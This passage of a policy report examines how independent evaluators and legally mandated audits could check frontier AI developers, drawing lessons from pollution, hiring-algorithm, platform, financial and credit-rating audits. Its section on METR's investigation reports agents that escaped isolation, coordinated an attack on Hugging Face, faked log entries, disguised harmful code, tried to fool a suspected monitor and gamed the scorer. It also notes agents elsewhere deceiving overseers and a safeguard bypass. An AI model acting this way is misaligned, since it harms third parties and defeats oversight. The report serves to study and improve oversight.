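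Large consulting firms can hire faster than these groups, but they are more likely to have other business with the developers. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

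The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, which the company describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Most of this experience is in model evaluation, but Illinois will require compliance audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that outside assessments up to December 2025 had mostly examined models' abilities and tendencies, and comparatively rarely how companies govern risk. That hasn't changed much. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four new agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Accounting firms know how to check compliance, so the first Illinois audits may depend more on them than on METR.

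### How much work the laws create

In 2027, Illinois will start listing the large frontier developers that file with it. Until then, any count of them is a guess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) names six companies that signed the White House accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Not all of them necessarily meet the legal thresholds, and other companies may. The drafters of the EU Code assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Ten is a reasonable working figure for both Illinois and the EU.

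Illinois would then need about ten compliance audits a year, which seems manageable. The EU Code could require far more work. If each of the ten companies releases two models a year that are too capable for the similarity exception, and each model needs an external evaluation for four risks, that makes 80 evaluations. If each evaluation takes three people 20 business days, the total is about 240 person-months, or a year's work for 20 people. Designing the tests and writing the reports might double that to 40 people.

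Forty people isn't many for such a rich industry, but it is more than METR's whole technical staff, who also do research. The 40 also can't replace one another, since a virologist can't take over a test of a model's hacking skill. Continuous assessment, which the FRONTIER Act and California's November report both propose, would need even more people. Apollo's team has six people, so a team that size at each of ten developers would employ 60 people all year. Apollo's team is examining only whether models might covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice.

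### What METR did at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a small team can do at short notice. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the exercises were scored.

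Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that the two sides had agreed on:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only being tested?
- What instructions did the agents have?
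- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to hide what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
- Did the exercise itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The original plan allowed two days on site, from July 29 to 31. OpenAI then invited the team back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, which brought the total to six days. METR published its report on August 26.

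The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have relied on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts.

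Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment for the investigation.

### What METR couldn't establish

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant, because copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR didn't catch it lying, but couldn't rule out that it had. It did make ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also failed to make clear that one agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

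To test whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the main board, but parts of many transcripts were missing. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments. METR thought a larger deception was unlikely but couldn't rule one out.

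METR couldn't question the model that carried out most of the attack either, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Under the agreed scope, METR didn't assess the matters a regulator would probably care about most: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its planned repairs would work. An attorney general checking whether OpenAI had broken its own framework would learn a lot about the agents from this report, but much less about the company.

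OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR believes that nothing important to its conclusions was left out without readers being told. But it also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

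Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of "completely inadequate human time". METR replies that nobody could have covered so much data in six days without AI. That is true, but it is also a reason to allow more time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has said elsewhere that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

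The central findings still seem sound. Thousands of messages show the agents cooperating, and no plausible number of reading errors would change that. The exact percentages and the accounts of the agents' motives deserve more caution.

OpenAI's firing of three employees in October may make its remaining staff more reluctant to answer outside evaluators' questions, whatever the reason for the firings. OpenAI cited what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of the three believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and OpenAI disputes this.

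### Can a test result support a legal finding?

A finding that a model is dangerous is easier to defend in court than a finding that it is safe. An evaluator who gets working instructions for a pathogen out of Heron has shown that Heron can provide them. If she doesn't get them, Heron may lack the knowledge, but that is only one of several possible explanations.

Another problem is that the model knows it is being tested. The Hugging Face agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded from it that OpenAI would have another model check their transcripts for cheating. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this imaginary check, so their behaviour depended partly on what they believed about the scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar problem at several companies, where agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions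 to finish, or to seem to have finished.

Scoring choices can affect a test score as much as the model does. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 35 are impossible, and an agent solves 40 of the others without cheating. Its score is 40 per cent if the evaluator counts every task, but 62 per cent if she excludes the impossible ones. If Alder's framework required extra safeguards above 50 per cent, that choice would decide whether Heron needed them.

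The Hugging Face agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that served as proof of a successful break-in. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained a code, so a dishonest agent could have scored 100 per cent where a stricter scorer would have failed it.

Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In November 2026, METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on staff interviews and internal data that the company had provided over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but its own team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's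 co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would have helped others to speed up too.

A developer's lawyers could use all this to challenge an evaluator's findings in court. Illinois courts admit evidence from a new scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept the method. Federal judges may also ask how often it gives wrong answers. An evaluator would struggle to say how often a test for biological risk is wrong, because nobody can safely check its predictions against real epidemics. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators test a model.

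### Why a compliance audit is easier to defend

A compliance auditor can avoid most of these problems because she checks what Alder did, not whether Heron is dangerous. Courts routinely decide facts about a company's conduct. Her finding that staff asked the 200 questions would be correct even if the questions could not predict harm.

Auditors are vulnerable because they depend on records. They have always had to consider whether a client's staff might falsify documents, but the Hugging Face agents also tried to falsify the logs of their own behaviour. An auditor who relies on logs from an AI agent should compare them with records the agent couldn't reach.

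Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization could not avoid judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Regulators could make this easier by specifying the test in advance. If a rule allowed at most 1 success in 100 attacks of a stated kind, the legal question would be whether Heron passed that test rather than whether it was safe, and an evaluator could answer it. Developers would then be tempted to train their models for that test and neglect everything else, but regulators could reduce the temptation by keeping the exact attacks secret and changing them often.

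### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this, and the higher levels require the auditor to take less on trust. Brundage works at AVERI, a new institute that promotes frontier auditing, and many of his co-authors work for evaluators, so some of them would benefit from more demand for audits.

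| Level | Typical work | What it could still miss | When the proposal expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through questions to the model | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months of work, with a view of some internals, many documents and interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
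| 3: high | Several years of continuous oversight, with full access | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Both dates for the higher levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. Continuous audits at the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

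These estimates may be too low for investigations of AI agents. At OpenAI, the credits alone for six days of work were worth about $400,000.

METR's review of Anthropic came close to the second level in some ways, since it lasted more than two months and drew on internal data and staff interviews. But it dealt with a few questions about the speed of progress, whereas an audit at that level would cover company practices more broadly.

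None of the laws adopted so far requires a particular level of assurance. An Illinois auditor who concludes that a developer "substantially complied" may have spent three weeks reading what the developer sent her, or six months checking it against logs and interviews. Her report must describe her methods, so an expert could probably tell which she did. A stated level of assurance would help other readers tell too, and would be easy to add.

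### Could government reviewers do it instead?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on November 17 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced a week earlier with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would assign those reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before its release and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it.

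Gottheimer is right about some risks. To judge whether Heron's advice on a nerve agent would really help an attacker, an evaluator may need classified knowledge of how such weapons work. Without it, she might flag a harmless answer or miss a dangerous detail. But she can check other things the laws cover, such as whether Alder published its framework, without a clearance, and much of the expertise on AI agents that evade control is outside government. The government could also give clearances to some private evaluators, as it already does with defence contractors.

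Private evaluators have security problems of their own. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker got into one of its systems and spent three weeks using free credits worth about $600,000. The credits were for publicly available models, so the attacker gained no access to secret ones. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing that the extra use didn't stand out. Security clearances wouldn't have prevented this, because they vet people rather than computer systems.

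The government wouldn't obviously have more capacity, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to keep up with the industry. Gottheimer's own bill allows for this problem by letting a developer release its model if the NSA misses the deadline.

Even a strong government institute can be unable to verify a model's safeguards before release. When the UK's institute tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal method of getting past OpenAI's safeguards after only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

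The capacity objection is therefore a good reason to give weapons tests to government, but a poor reason to give it all the other tests too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence. They also expect government to take part directly in audits at the highest assurance level, where auditors may need security clearances.

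### Paying for more evaluators

Donations pay for much of the current outside evaluation work, and donors can stop giving. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. By its estimate, each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company couldn't punish a harsh report by hiring someone else.

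Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours a similar pool of money from companies and governments. She compares the present system to the bond-rating business before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The fund appears to have enough money, but it would soon run short of people to do the audits. If six companies each paid the minimum of $10 million, the fund would have $60 million a year, enough for 60 audits at the second assurance level if each cost $1 million.

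Like California's Assembly committee, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that a mandate would help create the market for evaluators. Requiring assessments by default, they say, would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter it. They also want grants and competitions for evaluators, and official accreditation so that developers know whom to trust with secrets. Demand would probably draw in accountants and cybersecurity firms within a year or two, but it can't produce experienced biological-risk evaluators that quickly. A mandate that starts too early would leave developers competing for the few who exist.

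Teams of several organisations could help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for the skills it lacks. A university's virologists could then work on Heron alongside an established evaluator and gain the model evaluation experience that the EU Code requires before they can do the work on their own.

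## Do audits required by law work?

Nobody has completed an audit under a law on frontier AI, and the first ones in Illinois won't start until 2028. The nearest evidence comes from other fields where the law requires audits or gives weight to private ratings. Some of these audits caught violations, but many were unreliable, especially where the audited company chose the auditor and nobody re-checked the work.

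### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most rigorous evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have needed a yearly environmental audit. At most of the plants discussed here, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports the results to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as a frontier developer will in Illinois.

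Gujarat already had safeguards that Illinois lacks. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

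Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **A central pool.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, so the plant could neither reward a kind report nor withhold payment for a harsh one.
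- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

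Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired them. The reform therefore didn't work only by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

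Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' earnings, which suggests that pay mattered. That comparison wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The finding about incentives is relevant to Illinois, but the re-checks would be harder to copy there because some of an auditor's conclusions are judgments, which can't be measured again the way pollution can. A second auditor could check the original logs to see whether Alder's staff had asked Heron the 200 questions. But if the first auditor had judged a skipped test immaterial, the second might honestly disagree, and the disagreement alone wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

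Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than are likely to audit frontier AI developers in 2028. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit a company as complicated as Alder.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject because it requires audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish the results.

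*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains the main measure, the impact ratio. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor ratio.

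For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audits. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish.

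In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from a compliance website, reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, from a company that sells hiring tools, says the agency had identified no violations in two years. Both could be right if the agency never confirmed the violation it suspected. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency also did little to look for violations on its own, though it has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's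 recommendations.

Illinois avoids much of this uncertainty because its audit duty doesn't depend on how a customer uses a model. The exceptions in the EU Code of Practice create a problem more like New York's, since an outsider usually can't tell whether a company has used an exception properly.

Audit laws for frontier AI could easily have the same enforcement problem. Rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved, so a city agency that waits for complaints will receive few. Alder's customers are even less likely to notice that its auditor never checked the monitoring logs.

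The city's rules also left much of the method to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors had to work out how to access an algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois auditors will also have to decide what to examine, and they have no formula like the impact ratio for judging materiality.

### Large platforms in the European Union

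The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires audits at some companies that build frontier models, including Google and Meta. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these services must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply. The services' duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include harm to children, elections and fundamental rights.

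The first 19 audited services published their reports at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, did 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

The auditors found violations. Compact (2026) reports that every first-round report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. According to KPMG (2026), negative opinions fell from 11 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, while fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG, which performs some of these audits, describes this as a steady improvement. The platforms may have improved, but more lenient auditing could also produce these figures.

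Auditors were much less willing to judge how well companies had dealt with systemic risks. Albert found that only one service, X, received negative opinions on its duties on systemic risks in the first round. Most auditors checked whether a company had documented its risk assessment process, but generally not whether it had found the right risks or done enough about them.

In their contract for the Facebook audit, EY and Meta agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, according to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. EY's report used Meta's definitions of some unclear terms, such as 72 hours for acting "without undue delay" on a user's complaint, so EY was partly checking Meta against standards Meta had chosen. Holznagel also found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed and operated,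 although recommendation algorithms are an obvious source of risk.

Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. In its audit of Facebook, EY left out 14 provisions for this reason, arguing that the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

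Holznagel is right that this fear, though understandable, is a poor reason to stop auditing. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it could have given a conclusion based on the evidence it had and warned readers that other evidence might exist. In its rules for these audits, the European Commission expects auditors to help assess compliance "early on", which they can't do if they stop whenever an investigation begins.

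FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, criticised X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened an investigation. In one case, X claimed to have assessed risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on the duties under investigation, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld judgment on those duties. Albert sees the change as an attempt to avoid criticism. X may have had other reasons, but the law allowed it to replace a critical auditor with one that was likely to say less.

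Alder's auditor in Illinois would have a clearer task than EY had, at least if Alder's framework contained specific promises. The DSA is a better guide to how the FRONTIER Act might work, since licensed outsiders would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Without detailed guidance, they might fall back on checking documents, as most of the DSA's auditors did.

DSA audits will soon cover a leading AI product too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Its auditors will have to consider risks such as harm to minors and interference in elections, but they won't have to check whether the underlying model could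 help someone make a biological weapon.

### What inspections reveal about financial audits

Financial auditors have detailed standards and decades of experience, yet many still sign opinions without enough evidence. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found this problem in 29 per cent of the audits they examined in 2020, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024 (Ho, 2025, *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*).

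Results vary widely between firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports a combined deficiency rate of 8 per cent for the Big Four in the 2025 inspections, compared with 34 per cent for BDO USA and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

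These figures don't mean that the same share of company accounts was wrong. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risky areas, so their results may not represent a firm's overall work. Accounts can also be accurate even when the auditor collected too little evidence about them. But readers still had less reason to rely on these opinions than they would have assumed from the auditor's signature.

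The Big Four's latest improvement is hard to interpret. Their combined rate had been 20 per cent a year earlier, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The article favours leniency as an explanation but describes this as speculation, because most of the inspection process is secret.

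Inspectors can become too lenient, just as auditors can, but inspections still give investors some measure of how reliable auditors are. Illinois has no inspector for frontier AI audits, so if 40 per cent of those audits rested on too little evidence, the public might never find out.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined many loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Many of these securities received the highest rating, AAA, and later lost much of their value. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl describes how a bank could go to another agency if one refused to give the rating it wanted.

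Research supports the concern about who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Apart from the problem of payment, the agencies underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and a completely independent agency could have made the same mistake. An honest evaluator of Heron could likewise misjudge how many people might try to misuse it.

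Government rules made the rating errors more damaging by tying legal advantages to high ratings. Some investors were allowed to buy only highly rated securities, and banks could hold less capital against them. Issuers therefore had a reason to want an AAA rating even if nobody trusted the rating agency. Ohio's proposed presumption against liability could have a similar effect, because a developer would want the certificate for its value in court. The danger is smaller under the enacted version of California's SB 813, since a court may give an audit little weight.

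### Do audits create false assurance?

Scholl uses the failure of credit ratings to argue against a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs). He expects developers to choose the fastest and cheapest IVO that meets the government's minimum rules. A strict IVO would lose clients immediately, while a lenient one might face no penalty for a decade. Some customers wouldn't object to weak checks, because other people would bear much of the harm. The public might trust a model more because of a check that had found very little.

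He is replying to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. Freedman argues that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about a model from political decisions about how to regulate it. Freedman's proposal resembles the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed.

Supporters of independent verification can also point out that people already receive assurances about AI, mostly from the companies that sell it. Even a limited audit may expose a false claim, as FTI did when it asked X for a risk assessment that X couldn't produce. Labels such as the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could keep people from overestimating what an audit shows.

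Labels wouldn't solve the incentive problem, however. Scholl's case about incentives is strong where developers choose their own IVO and nobody re-checks its findings. His argument that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to improve testing is less convincing. Auditors in the Gujarat reform couldn't compete for clients within it, but they could still earn more by being accurate. A state could similarly give the most accurate IVOs more assignments.

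The state would first need a way to measure accuracy, which is difficult when the danger is a rare catastrophe. One possible way is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An agency could ask Alder to weaken the filter in a copy of Heron, then check whether the IVO noticed. An IVO that found planted faults might still miss unfamiliar ones, but the agency would have some evidence of the IVO's skill before a disaster.

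### Which design features mattered?

| System | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? | What is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | Numerical pollution limits |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The same limits |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | A city agency, rarely | A formula without a pass mark |
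| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The Commission, if it investigates | Broad legal duties |
| US audits of listed companies | Independent directors | The company | An oversight board, by sample | Detailed professional standards |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | Hardly anyone | The agency's own methods |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely | Mainly the developer's own framework |

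These systems differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove that any one feature caused success or failure. Only the Gujarat experiment compared two sets of rules under otherwise similar conditions.

The way auditors are selected and the way they are paid probably have to change together. Duflo and colleagues doubt that paying auditors from a central pool would work unless auditors were also assigned, because plants could still shop for a lenient one. X's change of auditor illustrates the problem, and Illinois also lets developers choose their auditors. California's idea of assigning evaluators would address selection, and a common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would address payment.

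**Re-checks** make false reports riskier. With about ten audits a year in Illinois, repeating one in five would leave most developers unchecked each year. A second team could instead re-check part of every audit. If Alder's auditor reported 100 facts about Alder's records and had invented 5 of them, a team that re-checked 20 at random would have a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one invention. This would cost much less than a second audit, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor had looked at the right records.

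**A clear standard** doesn't guarantee honest audits by itself. Gujarat's auditors had precise limits under the old rules and reported false numbers below them. But the precise limits let the researchers prove that the reports were false, which would have been much harder under the DSA's broad duties. Illinois could make its audits easier to re-check by requiring frameworks to state how many tests staff will run, on which version of the model, and what result will lead to more safeguards.

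**Penalties** affect what a company does with an honest report. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they had the most to fear from penalties, while plants slightly over the limit changed little. If the Illinois attorney general sues only over the most serious violations, a developer may not fix the smaller problems its audit finds.
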